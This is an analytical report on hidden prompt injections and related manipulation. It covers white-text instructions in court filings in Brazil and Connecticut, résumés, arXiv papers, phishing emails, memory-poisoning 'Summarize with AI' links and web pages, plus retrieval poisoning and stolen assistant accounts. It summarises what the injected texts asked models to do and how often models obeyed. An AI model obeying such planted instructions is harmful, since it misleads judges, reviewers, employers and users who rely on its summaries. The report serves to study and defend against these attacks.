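Recommendation is the rarest recorded use and may not be the most dangerous, though it appears to be. Someone who asks a chatbot for its opinion knows it is an opinion and can discount it, whereas someone who reads a summary may feel they have read the file. A draft can also influence a ruling even when the judge has already decided who wins, because it settles which of the loser's arguments the ruling answers.

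### What users check

None of these surveys measured reliance. The closest evidence is the judges' written comments to Jaitley and colleagues. In many of them, the judges insist on verification, and one judge treats an invented citation as grounds for dismissal. The São Paulo judge likewise told Galf that the court's use of AI was not "blind delegation" and that staff checked everything.

The people who described these good practices have an interest in being seen to follow them. Another of the American judges acknowledged that, with between 3,500 and 5,500 cases open at once, they were unlikely to find invented cases in lawyers' briefs unless the opposing side pointed them out. The comment was about lawyers' use of AI, but a judge that busy has no more time to check a clerk's summary than a lawyer's brief.

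Even people who check AI output carefully may check for the wrong thing. The American judges who said what they verified mostly described checking that the cited cases existed and supported the point. This is a sensible protection against fabrication, the fear they raised most often. It would not catch an omission like the tackle shop's missing figures, because there is no citation to look up for something a summary leaves out.

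## Court cases over instructions hidden in filings

Anyone with a case before a court can put text in front of the court's AI tools by filing a document. In 2026, judges in Brazil and the United States caught lawyers and litigants hiding instructions to AI in their filings. These are the best-documented attempts to influence decision-makers through an AI assistant, but nobody has shown that any of them changed a ruling.

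### Parauapebas

A Brazilian labour judge fined two lawyers about R$84,250 over an instruction to AI hidden in the petition that opened their client's case. The instruction, in white letters on a white page, was for any AI that read the petition to contest it only superficially and leave its documents unchallenged, whatever other commands the AI received. The client, a worker in Parauapebas, in northern Brazil, had sued an employer over three years of unregistered work. The employer never answered the claim or came to the hearing, and on 12 May 2026 the judge upheld part of the claim. The fine was 10% of the claim's value of R$842,500.87.

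Sagin, who chairs a state bar association's AI committee, describes the ruling in *Quando a petição vira armadilha* as Brazil's first public precedent for punishing lawyers over prompt injection. Brazilian law normally leaves it to the bar to discipline lawyers, but the judge held that this rule protects lawyers' independence in representing clients and does not cover sabotage of the courts. The judge also held that the offence was complete once the lawyers had filed the document, whether or not any AI followed the instructions. That makes sense as a deterrent, but it meant the court didn't need to find out how the text would have affected its AI tool.

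The judge treated the instruction as an attack on the court, but the wording suggests it was aimed at the employer's lawyer. The defendant, not the judge, contests the petition and challenges the documents attached to it. The lawyers probably imagined the employer's lawyer pasting the petition into a chatbot and asking for a draft defence.

The judge's reading also has some support. According to Lerer's *When Text Became a Weapon*, the judge reasoned that whoever inserted the text must have known the court used AI, which the lawyers would know but their client probably would not. A court tool that obeyed the text might also have overlooked gaps in the worker's evidence. But a lawyer who only suspected the other side of using a chatbot would have had an equally good reason to write it. Sagin allows for both the court's tool and the other side's chatbot as targets.

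The lawyers publicly rejected the fine and said they had meant to protect their client from AI itself (Tavares, 2026, *A tentativa 'invisível' de manipular a Justiça com IA que preocupa tribunais*). This explanation fits either target, but it doesn't fit the instruction very well, because the instruction asked for a superficial reading and a lawyer worried about machine errors would presumably ask for a careful one.

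If the hidden text was aimed at opposing counsel, a court can't easily block the attack. A judge could read every page without AI and still reach a different result because one side's chatbot had produced a weak defence. In Parauapebas, nobody filed a defence, so the text can't have had that effect.

Accounts also differ on how the text was discovered. The court uses Galileu, the generative AI tool of Brazil's labour courts, to process incoming documents. Lerer writes that the text was discovered when Galileu processed the petition, and that a clerk then made it visible by changing the font colour. Kumar and Kumar (2026), in *When the Filing Talks to the Machine*, say that the court's system caught and blocked the instruction. Sagin, however, credits the judge with noticing something odd about the document's formatting.

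Most likely, Galileu flagged the petition and a person then exposed the text. If so, this is rare evidence from a working court about the effect link, the chance that a model acts on text that reaches it. The model did not act on the text in this case, but this is a single result from a crudely worded instruction that may not have been meant for a court's tool.

### São Paulo, Minas Gerais and Paraíba

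The target is much clearer in a São Paulo case from the following week. On 19 May a judge ordered a lawyer to explain white text in a petition against a bank. The text asked any AI agent to waive the court fees, grant any urgent relief the petition sought and summon the bank, on the grounds that all the documents were in order. Only a court can do those things, so the text was probably aimed at an AI tool used by the court. These are also routine early steps, so a court with many similar bank cases might well want to automate them.

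The lawyer had filed the petition in 2025, so the text had been in the court's records for more than four months before anyone acted on it. The court told Tavares it found the text through "adequate and supervised" use of its own AI tools. The lawyer's firm said many people helped draft its documents and that it was investigating where the text came from.

In Ibirité, in the state of Minas Gerais, a lawyer suing Banco BMG hid an instruction in a 20-page appeal, asking a chatbot to slant any summary towards the plaintiff and against the bank. The bank's lawyers found the text and told the court, and on 29 May the judge fined the lawyer R$8,100. Of all the Brazilian cases, this one is closest to the doctored response in the fishing consultation, because the instruction was meant to slant a summary and left the ruling to the judge.

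The penalties in Paraíba, in the north-east, were heavier. In June a judge in the town of Sousa fined a lawyer R$32,800 over hidden commands in a petition, according to PB Agora's *Advogado é multado em quase R$ 33 mil por inserir comandos ocultos* (2026). PB Agora's *Caso inédito* (2026) reported at the end of the month that an appeal judge had refused the lawyer's request to suspend the penalty. Two weeks later the president of the state bar suspended two lawyers from practice while the bar investigated hidden commands in petitions. PB Agora's *Advogados da PB são suspensos por suspeita de tentarem manipular IA* (2026) describes the suspensions as precautionary.

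### Brazil's highest courts

By September the practice had reached the Supreme Federal Court. The court's technology office alerted the office of Justice Cristiano Zanin to two identical hidden passages in an appeal. The lawyer's client had obtained a civil service post under a racial quota, and the state courts had annulled the appointment. *Zanin e Moraes votam para multar advogado em primeiro caso* (Macia, 2026) describes a text of more than 400 words, under a heading that introduced strong arguments for granting the appeal. The text set out the client's side and suggested an outcome for the case.

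Apart from that suggestion, all of the hidden text could have gone into the visible part of the appeal. It's closer to advocacy than to a command, which may make it harder to defend against, because a model can ignore a command but is supposed to take the appellant's arguments into account when it summarises an appeal. Hiding them gave the client extra arguments that the other side couldn't see or answer.

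The lawyer admitted everything, took personal responsibility and said the client had known nothing about it. The lawyer attributed the act to distress that the lower courts had not examined the client's point. On 25 September, the first day of an online vote, Zanin and Justice Alexandre de Moraes voted for a fine of two minimum wages, or R$3,242. Zanin said he did not use AI in his analysis of cases.

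Five days later Moraes fined a different lawyer R$5,000. This lawyer represented a defendant in the prosecutions over the attacks of 8 January 2023 on Brazil's main government buildings. Pontes (2026), in *Moraes multa em R$ 5 mil advogado que tentou burlar sistema*, reports that the court's technical staff found a hidden instruction to refuse all of GPT's commands. They classed it as a possible attempt to bypass security mechanisms or override the system's own instructions. Moraes also referred the lawyer to the bar and asked federal prosecutors to consider whether there had been a crime.

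It's hard to see what the lawyer's client stood to gain. Taken literally, the instruction would have made a tool refuse to work, and the court's staff would then have read the document itself. Under NIST's taxonomy, that would be an attack on availability rather than on the integrity of a summary.

The lawyer denied inserting the text and said a colleague had prepared the document, which the lawyer had only filed. By early November the lawyer had appealed, according to RedeTV!'s *Advogado é multado por comando escondido para driblar IA no STF* (2026). The defence is hard to check but could be true, because invisible text survives when someone copies a document or reuses it as a template, and a lawyer who opens a colleague's file sees nothing unusual. The Parauapebas judge held whoever signed the document responsible for its contents.

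The largest count for a single court comes from the Superior Court of Justice, the highest court for most questions of federal law. *STJ encontra comandos ocultos em pelo menos 40 peças processuais* (Bonin, 2026) reports that the court opened an internal inquiry in May and had found hidden commands in at least 40 filings by 11 November. In one murder case, the petition contained a hidden instruction for any AI reading it to interpret it in favour of the defence.

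The forty filings may come from fewer than forty people, since one firm's template could account for several of them. At the start of November, the television programme Fantástico reported 83 cases nationwide, including those from this court. If the two figures are comparable, this court accounts for nearly half of the known cases. It could be a particularly tempting target, but its count may also be high because it had spent almost six months looking for hidden instructions.

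Luis Felipe Salomão, one of the court's judges, told Bonin that all the systems it uses daily have barriers against this kind of fraud. Sagin was less confident about Brazilian courts in general, concluding from public documentation that they mostly rely on people to review the output and do not filter hidden text out of incoming files. In some courts, hidden text may be almost certain to reach the model. Mato Grosso's tool LexIA, for example, automatically loads the case file into the model.

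### *Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group*

Matthew Elliott, who had no lawyer, is the first person known to have been sanctioned by an American court for hiding instructions to AI in a filing. He was suing a weight-loss surgery company in Connecticut over alleged privacy violations and discrimination. In July 2026, after a clerk refused to enter a default against the company, Elliott filed a new motion with instructions in tiny white type for any AI model reviewing it to agree with the motion and correct the clerk's refusal. He repeated part of the text in a second filing.

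A Louisiana judge had warned of this a year earlier, according to Techdirt's *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings*. The Connecticut court found the text without any software. *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks* (Bush and Gray, 2026) reports that Judge Walter Spader was reviewing the documents on paper when he noticed unusual white space. White letters still take up room on a printed page even though they can't be seen.

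Spader decided the motion from a printed copy, and the court does not use AI to review filings. He wrote that the instruction therefore "had no impact on a ruling" but that the attempt itself was wrong. He compared it to an ex parte communication, a private approach to the court that the other side can't hear or answer. 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* quotes him asking readers to imagine a party using an automated agent to communicate secretly with a juror during a trial.

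The juror comparison explains why a court would punish an attempt that failed, but it implies a bigger role for the AI tool than most courts admit to. A juror decides the case, while a tool that summarises motions is more like a law clerk, whose memo a judge can check against the file. How much a hidden message could influence the result would depend on how often the judge checks.

Elliott defended the hidden text as an audit. Some earlier orders had consisted of the single word "DENIED", and Elliott wanted to know whether anyone was reading the filings. In an email to 404 Media, Elliott argued that either the court used no AI and nobody would ever discover the text, or an AI system would come across it, which would prove that the court had one.

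This is partly reasonable, because a litigant has no easy way to find out whether a court uses AI to read filings. Few Brazilian judges systematically disclose that they use AI, and in the Instituto dos Advogados Brasileiros' *Prompt injection em petições judiciais* (2026), a member of that lawyers' institute proposed a study of what transparency courts owe litigants. Hidden text can also be a legitimate test. Kumar and Kumar note that Spader's decision mentions a professor who hid a trap word in an exam and caught students cheating with AI. Elliott also got an answer, because Spader stated publicly that the court does not use AI on filings.

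It was badly designed as an audit, though. The professor's trap word could only reveal that a machine had read the exam, whereas Elliott's text asked for a favourable result. If the court had granted the motion, nobody could have told whether an AI had obeyed the text or the judge had found the argument convincing. Elliott's two outcomes also omit what happened, a person spotting the text, and the possibility that an AI would read it and ignore it.

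Spader did not believe the explanation. He pointed out that anyone who wanted to raise the court's possible use of AI could have done so in plain, visible words. Elliott had also kept hiding text after the court's warning, including a greeting and a video link on the morning of the hearing. Elliott said these were jokes.

Elliott and the lawyer in Zanin's case both said they acted because they felt a court had turned them down without considering their argument. More transparency about how courts use AI would not satisfy everyone who feels that way, but it would make hidden instructions much harder to excuse as an audit.

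404 Media gave Elliott's motion to ChatGPT and asked for a decision, and ChatGPT ruled against the motion. When asked about hidden instructions, ChatGPT replied that it had noticed and ignored them. The ruling is better evidence than the reply, because a model's account of its own reasoning may be wrong. But this was one test of one assistant, and it asked for a verdict, whereas a court is more likely to ask for a summary. According to Techdirt, lawyers who ran similar tests found that some models pointed out the hidden text and others did not.

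Spader does use AI for other work. For this decision he used Google's Gemini to translate the Parauapebas ruling, which he cited, and an AI feature in Westlaw to check his authorities. The Parauapebas ruling quotes the lawyers' hidden instruction in full. If Spader gave Gemini the whole document, he put a prompt injection into his own AI tool while working on a decision that punished another. There's no sign that it did any harm, and an instruction about contesting petitions is unlikely to affect a translation. But a court that doesn't use AI on filings may still use it on other documents that contain such instructions.

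### How the cases compare

| Case | Apparent target | Who or what found the text | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parauapebas | opposing counsel's AI, or the court's | probably Galileu, then a clerk | R$84,250 fine, referral to the bar |
| São Paulo | the court's AI | the court, using its AI tools | order to explain |
| Ibirité | any chatbot asked for a summary | the bank's lawyers | R$8,100 fine |
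| Supreme Federal Court (Zanin) | the court's AI | the court's technology office | two votes for a R$3,242 fine |
| Supreme Federal Court (Moraes) | any GPT-based tool | the court's technical staff | R$5,000 fine, referral to the bar and prosecutors |
| *Elliott* | the court's AI | a person reading on paper | loss of electronic filing |

The courts in Parauapebas and São Paulo had AI tools that processed filings, and those tools appear to have helped expose the hidden text. Zanin and Spader both said they did not use AI to analyse the filings before them. Nobody has shown that the hidden text changed a ruling in any of the six cases, and there are good reasons to think it did not in Parauapebas and *Elliott*. Finding out whether it did in São Paulo would require checking how the court handled the petition's requests before the text was discovered, and whether an AI tool helped draft any of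 its orders.

Whether these penalties deter anyone depends heavily on the chance of getting caught. Suppose a hypothetical lawyer keeps 30% of whatever a client wins. A fine of 10% of the claim, as in Parauapebas, is then a third of the lawyer's fee for winning the full claim. Ignoring any suspension, hiding text in a filing pays only if it raises the chance of winning by more than a third of the chance of getting caught. If the chance of getting caught is 50%, the hidden text would have to add about 17 percentage points to the chance of winning, which is a lot to expect from a line of white text. If it is 3%, one point is enough. The fines in the two Supreme Court cases were small, and a party with a great deal at stake could treat fines of that size as a minor expense.

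Elliott lost the right to file electronically and now has to bring paper filings to the clerk's office. This mild penalty deals directly with the problem, since white text disappears in print. Elliott objected that light grey text could survive printing and scanning, which may well be true.

The remedy is also hard to apply at other bodies. Bush and Gray point out that the US patent office charges $400 for a paper application and that its examiners use an AI search tool on applications. Outsiders can submit earlier publications for the file on someone else's application, so a competitor who wants a rival's patent narrowed could use a submission to plant hidden instructions. Bush and Gray describe this as a risk and don't report an actual case.

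### Attempts that nobody finds

All of these cases are known because someone found the hidden text, so they are a poor sample of what people attempt. Most obviously, they don't show how many attempts there were. The 40 hidden commands found in filings at the Superior Court of Justice imply a total of about 50 if the court finds 80% of them, or about 1,000 if it finds 4%. The detection rate can't be worked out from the count alone.

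The known cases are also likely to be the crudest. Anyone can expose white text by selecting the page and pasting it into a plain text editor. It's much harder to catch a lawyer who tailors visible paragraphs to a court's summariser, or who attaches a misleading exhibit that the tool will treat as accurate. That may not be an offence, because lawyers have always written for whoever reads their work.

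The most serious difficulty is that successful attempts are less likely to be discovered. Hidden text leads to a court case when a tool flags it. If the tool obeys the text instead, the summary looks normal and nobody has a reason to investigate. The record would therefore consist almost entirely of failures whether most of the undiscovered attempts had worked or all of them had failed. They may well all have failed, because current models usually ignore simple commands of this kind.

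In litigation, unlike in many other official decisions, the opposing side gets a copy of every filing and has an incentive to examine it closely and report what it finds. This protection was enough in the Ibirité case. In a public consultation, the losing side might never open the winning side's response.

Better evidence could emerge if a losing party tried to overturn a ruling on the grounds that hidden text had influenced it. Alcântara (2026) has proposed legal grounds for such a challenge in Brazil. Judges have been able to punish attempts to use hidden instructions without asking whether they worked, but a party seeking to annul a ruling would presumably have to show that the text affected it.

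The other would be a search of old filings. Sagin notes that Brazil's national repository of court data, Codex, held about 3.6 billion documents in plain text by 2023, and argues that an audit could easily find hidden commands among them. It would turn up attempts that nobody noticed at the time, including any that worked. Researchers could compare the results of those cases with those of similar cases. They would also need to know which rulings involved AI, but most courts in the CNJ's survey did not record this automatically.

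## Attempts observed outside the courts

Clerks and opposing parties find hidden instructions in court filings one at a time, by chance. Outside the courts, researchers have searched in bulk for similar text in email links, web pages, job applications and scientific papers. Unlike the court cases, some of these searches give a rate as well as a count. But nearly all of them measure only attempts, because the researchers did not check whether the text affected the person it was meant to influence.

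### Links that ask an assistant to remember a company

Some company websites have a button labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking it opens the reader's AI assistant with a request for a summary already filled in. In February 2026, Microsoft reported that some of these requests also include instructions to remember the company as a trusted source, or to recommend it first in future.

Over 60 days, Microsoft's security researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic and found about 50 distinct prompts of this kind. They came from 31 companies in 14 industries, including finance, health and legal services. All 31 were real businesses, and one sold security products. The most aggressive prompts were written to store whole paragraphs of advertising copy. The researchers traced the practice to freely available tools marketed as a way to get websites cited more often in AI answers.

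This is memory poisoning for marketing. Microsoft illustrates the danger with an invented finance chief who clicks such a button on a blog post and forgets about it. Weeks later, the executive asks the assistant to compare cloud suppliers, gets a very favorable report on the company that planted the note, and commits millions to it.

Nobody has shown that this happened to a real finance chief. Microsoft counted the different prompts in circulation but gave no figures for how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the note, or how many later answers changed because of it. It said that success varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce previously reported behaviour. An attentive user could also notice the request, since all of it appears in the assistant's input box.

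Some of the missing figures would be fairly easy to get. Microsoft gives its customers a search that lists which staff clicked links like these, and most assistants let users view their saved memories, so a large company could find out how many of the people who clicked now have the note.

### Instructions on web pages

In the largest search, an April 2026 study, Khodayari and colleagues examined about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Their sample contained 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). They searched it for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of injected instructions, then reviewed the 27,860 matches to remove tutorials, news articles and other pages that only discussed the subject. Most of the instructions they found were in parts of a page the browser doesn't show.

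They confirmed 12,075 instructions on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in every million. The pages belonged to only 285 hosts. Two other sources, which scan for internet-connected servers, raised the total to 15,387.

Only 1,521 of these instructions, about 10%, tried to steer the AI system toward presenting a product, source or person more favorably. More than half (8,894) tried to disrupt the system, mostly by making it produce junk. Another 4,093 tried to stop AI systems from reusing personal or copyrighted material, and 3,096 tried to expose automated visitors. (An instruction could fall into more than one category.) The closest examples to influencing a consequential decision about someone were 48 instructions, on 23 hosts, that promoted a job candidate to hiring software. The study has no category for instructions aimed at officials, judges or executives.

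Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether 100 of the instructions worked. They gave the pages to 13 models in four formats and asked for a summary. Small models followed the instructions up to 8% of the time when they received the page as plain text. The closed-weight commercial models followed them in 5 of 800 runs. In six runs across all the models, a model pointed out the injected instruction but still followed it.

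Those low rates are reassuring about the instructions now on the web, but less reassuring about steering. Many of the instructions asked for something absurd, such as a string of random numbers in place of a summary. A model may be more likely to follow a request that fits the task. The search could also find only known phrases, mostly in English. It would have missed a page of invented sales figures that contained no command, or a page that shows its instructions only to AI visitors.

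Google ran a similar search on several editions of the same archive. Its Gemini model sorted the matches, and people checked the results. Google found mainly pranks, search-engine marketing and attempts to keep AI systems away, along with a few crude attempts to steal data. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gave no count, so the increase could be a handful of pages or thousands.

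Criminals have started to use the method too. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two campaigns that the security company Zscaler found. In both, the attackers pushed their sites up the search results so that AI agents would be more likely to find them. One site posed as software documentation to run a payment scam, and the other impersonated a cryptocurrency service. The attacks combined retrieval poisoning with hidden instructions, but they targeted agents that could act on their own.

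### Job applications

Hidden text is far more common in job applications than on web pages. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 196,682 résumés from hireEZ, a recruitment software company, some of whose staff worked on the study. Software looked for text that a machine could extract but a person could not see, such as white or tiny lettering. A language model then judged whether each passage was a deliberate attempt to influence screening. This process flagged 2,030 résumés, about 1%.

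The researchers' own checks don't quite support their claim that this is a conservative lower bound. They ran a second detector on 62,029 of the résumés and inspected samples by hand. The first detector had flagged 793 of these, of which they estimate about 683 were genuine. The second found another 41 genuine cases. That makes about 724, so judging by the known cases, the first detector overcounted slightly. Both detectors could have missed others. The researchers found none in 100 résumés that both had cleared, but a sample that small could easily miss a problem affecting one résumé in a hundred.

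In more than 90% of the flagged résumés, the applicants hid lists of skills, made-up experience, or requirements copied from the job advertisement, rather than instructions. By the study's percentages, only about 140 résumés, or one in 1,400, contained an instruction. Zhang and colleagues suggest that applicants prefer hidden keywords because they work on more kinds of screening software. Older software that matches keywords would count a hidden skill but would not act on an instruction to hire the applicant.

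The dates support this explanation. From late 2019 to 2023, between 0.6% and 0.8% of résumés in the dataset that goes back furthest already contained hidden text, mostly before employers had language models to screen with. Much of what the study calls prompt injection is therefore an old way of cheating that also works on language models. The rate rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% by the second half of 2025. Zhang and colleagues attribute the rise to publicity about prompt injection and the fall to applicants' fear of getting caught, which are both reasonable guesses.

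A hidden skill, like the false signs of popularity that misled DeepSeek-R1, is false evidence rather than a command. Software that looks for commands therefore tends to miss it. Two existing detectors of this kind caught only 7% and 5% of the confirmed cases in a test set.

The study couldn't show whether the hidden text got anyone hired. The résumé data didn't include hiring decisions, and the researchers chose not to test the text on live systems to avoid harming real applicants.

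### Scientific papers

A peer reviewer recommends whether to accept a paper and, like a judge, assesses a long document by someone with a stake in the outcome. In July 2025, Nikkei Asia reported that researchers were hiding instructions to AI reviewers in their papers. For *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, Lin (2025) then searched the preprint server arXiv for typical phrases and found 18 such papers, most in batches with identically worded instructions. Ten contained a simple request for a positive review, and five contained a request that the model recommend acceptance.

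The other three were more sophisticated and gave the model an outline for the whole review, with four strengths to praise and a few trivial weaknesses to mention. The resulting review would look balanced, so an editor would have less reason to distrust it than one that contained only praise.

Eighteen is a minimum, because authors gain nothing from leaving the text in the public version of a paper and the careful ones presumably removed it. Lin found no examples on four other preprint servers or in published papers at that time. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) reported that some were in print by November 2026. On the same day, Times Higher Education's *AI prompt paper retracted by publisher after investigation* (2026) reported that the publisher Taylor & Francis had retracted a paper containing instructions to write a positive review. Publication doesn't show that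 the hidden text worked, since the reviewers may never have used AI, or may have liked the paper.

Some authors say they were setting a trap for reviewers who broke the rules by using AI. One of them told *LLM Usage and Manipulation in Peer Review* (Blog of the APA, 2025) that it was like putting hot sauce in your lunch to catch the colleague who keeps stealing it. The conference rejected the paper. Lin replies that a real trap would ask for something useless to the author, such as a review of a different paper. All 18 papers contained requests for praise, which would help their authors. Matthew Elliott's "audit" of the Connecticut court has the same flaw.

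The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) rejected the excuse as well. In a statement added to its *Publication Ethics* in July 2025, ICML compared hidden requests for praise to offering a reviewer a bribe, which is misconduct even though reviewers aren't supposed to take bribes. It had found a handful of cases among papers already accepted, but let them stand because the conference was about a week away. The much harsher rules for 2026, in ICML's *Peer-review Ethics*, allow the conference to reject every submission by an author whose paper contains an injected prompt, even if some of its authors didn't know about it.

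Another large conference, ICLR, treats the practice as collusion if the hidden text leads an AI to write a positive review. This rule is harder to enforce because someone has to establish that a model wrote the review and that the hidden text made it positive. The Brazilian judge in Parauapebas avoided this problem by treating the filing itself as the offence. New guidelines in South Korea also ban hidden prompts, according to Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026).

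### What happened when a conference hid its own text

The best field evidence that hidden text can get past a human reader comes from the organisers of ICML. The conference assigned some reviewers to a policy of using no AI, which they had all either chosen or said they would accept (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*). The organisers then added an invisible instruction to every submitted paper for any language model to include two particular phrases in its review. They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so a reviewer would almost never use both by chance.

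Both phrases appeared in 795 reviews by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use AI. The organisers checked every case by hand, deleted the reviews, and rejected 497 papers connected with 398 of the reviewers.

These cases got through four of the five links from a tampered input to a changed decision. The reviewer gave the paper to a model, the model followed the hidden text, the result stayed in the finished review, and the reviewer submitted it under their own name. The last link, a changed decision, is missing because the phrases were harmless and the organisers removed the reviews. This happened even though the method was public knowledge for almost the whole review period.

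The success rate can't be calculated from the 795 reviews, because nobody knows how many other reviewers used AI and either noticed the text or rewrote the output. The organisers think they caught only the most careless reviewers. When they tested the instruction on leading models shortly before the submission deadline, most of the models followed it more than 80% of the time.

That figure is very different from the 5 runs in 800 in which commercial models obeyed instructions from web pages. The tests differed in several ways, but the gap is most likely due to what the text asked for. A request to include a certain phrase in a review is normal and compatible with the task, unlike a request to replace a summary with random numbers. A request that steers a summary can be just as modest, but asking for praise is less innocent than asking for a particular phrase, and a model might treat the two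 differently. Lin also found that hidden text had no effect when the user explicitly asked the model for critical comments.

NeurIPS, another leading machine-learning conference, used the same trap in 2026. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) describes a reviewer who converted a paper to Word format, saw the hidden text, and rejected the paper because he thought its authors had put it there. He withdrew his objection after finding similar text in a second paper. A court or ministry that tested its own staff this way would need to make sure that nobody blamed the people who submitted the documents.

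### Emails written for two readers

In October 2026 the email security company Barracuda described a phishing campaign in which each email targeted both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the email contained an ordinary lure for the reader, a password-protected attachment with the password supplied, and hidden text for the assistant. If the reader overlooked the email, the assistant might describe it as legitimate or urgent in its inbox summary, and the reader might go back and open it.

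The assistant lends the email credibility, because a person who has learned to distrust urgent emails from strangers may still trust their own assistant when it lists such an email as a priority.

Another of Barracuda's examples is closer to steering a decision. An invoice email contained a hidden instruction to add a false priority to the summary, telling the employee to change a supplier's payment details so that the next payment would go to the attacker. Getting the person to act is much easier for a thief than for a lobbyist trying to influence a minister who is weighing up a consultation, because changing payment details looks like routine work and the employee wouldn't need persuading.

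Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was, and Mascellino reports no case in which an assistant passed on the false message or anyone lost money. The company sells protection against such emails, so it has a reason to publicise them, but that doesn't make its examples less real.

### The Pravda network

Apart from the hidden skills in résumés, everything described so far depends on giving a model an instruction. The Pravda network, a group of around 150 pro-Russian websites, is the best-known suspected case of retrieval poisoning without instructions. Its sites republish millions of articles a year from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin sources, in dozens of languages. They attract few human readers, which led some researchers to suspect that the intended audience is AI systems that search the web or train on it.

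In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, published a test of ten leading chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread. It asked about each story neutrally, then as if it were true, and then as someone who wanted to spread it. The chatbots repeated the false stories in 33% of their answers.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much lower rate when they put their own questions to four chatbots, with 5% of the answers repeating disinformation. About 8% referred to a Pravda site, and most of those included a warning that the source was unverified or disputed. The researchers concluded that chatbots cite these sites mainly when reliable outlets haven't covered a subject, and they found little evidence that the network had manipulated the models.

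Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in the questions. Two of NewsGuard's three wordings pushed the chatbot towards the false answer, so its 33% figure mostly reflects how chatbots respond to leading questions. Neither figure estimates how often an ordinary user, or an official, would come across the network's claims.

The coverage-gap explanation is reassuring for major news stories but not for narrow topics. Thousands of reliable articles cover a major battle in Ukraine, but an adviser's question about a fishing quota, a minor port or a little-known bidder might turn up only three pages, one of which anyone could have written. If gaps are the real weakness, someone trying to influence one obscure decision doesn't need millions of articles.

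In August 2025, NewsGuard's regular test found that chatbots repeated false news claims 35% of the time, up from 18% a year earlier. The chatbots had also stopped declining to answer in that period, which gave them more chances to be wrong. The test covers false claims from any source, so it can't settle the dispute about the Pravda network. All of these figures are from 2025 or earlier, and companies have since replaced the models behind the chatbots.

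### Who is behind the attempts

| Where | Who placed the text | Whose judgement it could affect | How far the evidence goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Summarize with AI" links | companies promoting themselves | anyone who clicks | prompts in circulation |
| Web pages | mostly the sites' own operators | mostly nobody's, since the main targets are crawlers | tests of whether models obey |
| Job applications | applicants | recruiters | text in the files |
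| Scientific papers | authors | reviewers and editors | text in the files |
| ICML's own trap | the conference's organisers | reviewers | reviews that people submitted |
| Phishing emails | criminals | employees | text in the emails |
| Pravda network | a pro-Russian publisher | anyone asking about its subjects | chatbots' answers |

Most of the people trying to influence a judgement in these studies are promoting themselves to get a job, a publication or more customers. They were already entitled to submit a document or publish a page, like the litigants who hid text in court filings. The phishing emails and the two web campaigns involved criminals. The Pravda network is the only case with a plausible link to a state's aims, and it publishes for a general audience.

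None of these attempts was aimed at a named official. The phishing email that Barracuda analysed came from a public-sector domain and showed the same mailbox as sender and recipient, but Mascellino names neither the organisation nor the person. Applicants and authors try to influence a particular decision but usually don't know who will make it.

However, these searches were unlikely to find a targeted attempt. Google and Khodayari et al. searched public pages for familiar phrases, while Microsoft looked for requests to remember a source. An instruction written for one minister's AI assistant would more likely be in a private email or a briefing paper, and it might not use any of those phrases. Someone would have to search the ministry's inboxes and document stores to find it, and the ministry might well keep the discovery secret.

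## Incidents and audits of tampered accounts, assistants and models

Text hidden in a document works only if the model follows it, but someone who has the user's sign-in, or who works for the company that runs the assistant, can change its settings or standing instructions directly. In the known incidents, outsiders who gained this kind of access mostly sought data or money. In the clearest case of someone changing what an assistant told its users, an insider at the company that ran it made the change, which affected all its users.

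### Stolen sign-ins and copied chats

Infostealers are malicious programs that copy saved passwords and active sessions from browsers. Criminals then sell this data in bulk. In June 2023 Group-IB, a security company that monitors these markets, reported that it found ChatGPT sign-ins in the data from 101,134 infected devices over the previous year. OpenAI replied that the malware was on people's own devices and that nobody had broken into its systems. IBM later reported in its annual threat report that more than 300,000 ChatGPT sign-ins were exposed in 2025.

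These figures count stolen sign-ins, whether or not anyone used them to take over an account. An infostealer copies whatever the browser has saved, so a thief who wants bank passwords collects assistant sign-ins too and may never use them. Neither company established how many buyers signed in or what they did next. Group-IB was mainly worried about chat histories, where employees leave confidential correspondence and code. IBM warned that an intruder could also manipulate the assistant's output, but it did not describe a case of this happening.

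An intruder in the fishing adviser's account could easily check which consultation was coming up and type in the saved note about keeping objections brief.

Browser extensions have exposed far more conversations than infostealers are known to have exposed. In December 2025, Koi Security reported that a free VPN extension with more than six million Chrome users had been copying their chats with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other assistants since a July update. The operator passed the data to an affiliated broker for marketing analysis. Soon afterwards, OX Security found two more extensions, with a combined total of about 900,000 downloads, that imitated a legitimate AI product and sent users' chats to a third party's server every 30 minutes.

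In both reports the operators copied the conversations without changing them. But an extension that can read a page can often change it too. LayerX, another security company, demonstrated in July 2025 that an extension could add text to a user's request to an assistant. An extension could also rewrite the answer on the screen. The supplier's records would then contain only the original answer, and an investigator who relied on them would miss the change.

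### The Salesloft Drift tokens

Drift is a chatbot that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. It connects to a company's other systems, such as its Salesforce customer records, through access tokens, which let one program into another without a password. Salesloft, which owns Drift, found that an intruder had access to its code repository between March and June 2025 and later took customers' tokens from Drift's cloud systems.

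Google's threat intelligence group found that between 8 and 18 August the intruder used the tokens to export large amounts of data from customers' Salesforce accounts, then searched it for passwords and keys to other systems. The intruder also read email in a small number of Google accounts connected to Drift. Google estimated that the theft affected more than 700 organisations. Cloudflare, one of them, reported that the intruder had copied the text of its customer support cases. The company found 104 of its own tokens in the stolen material and replaced them.

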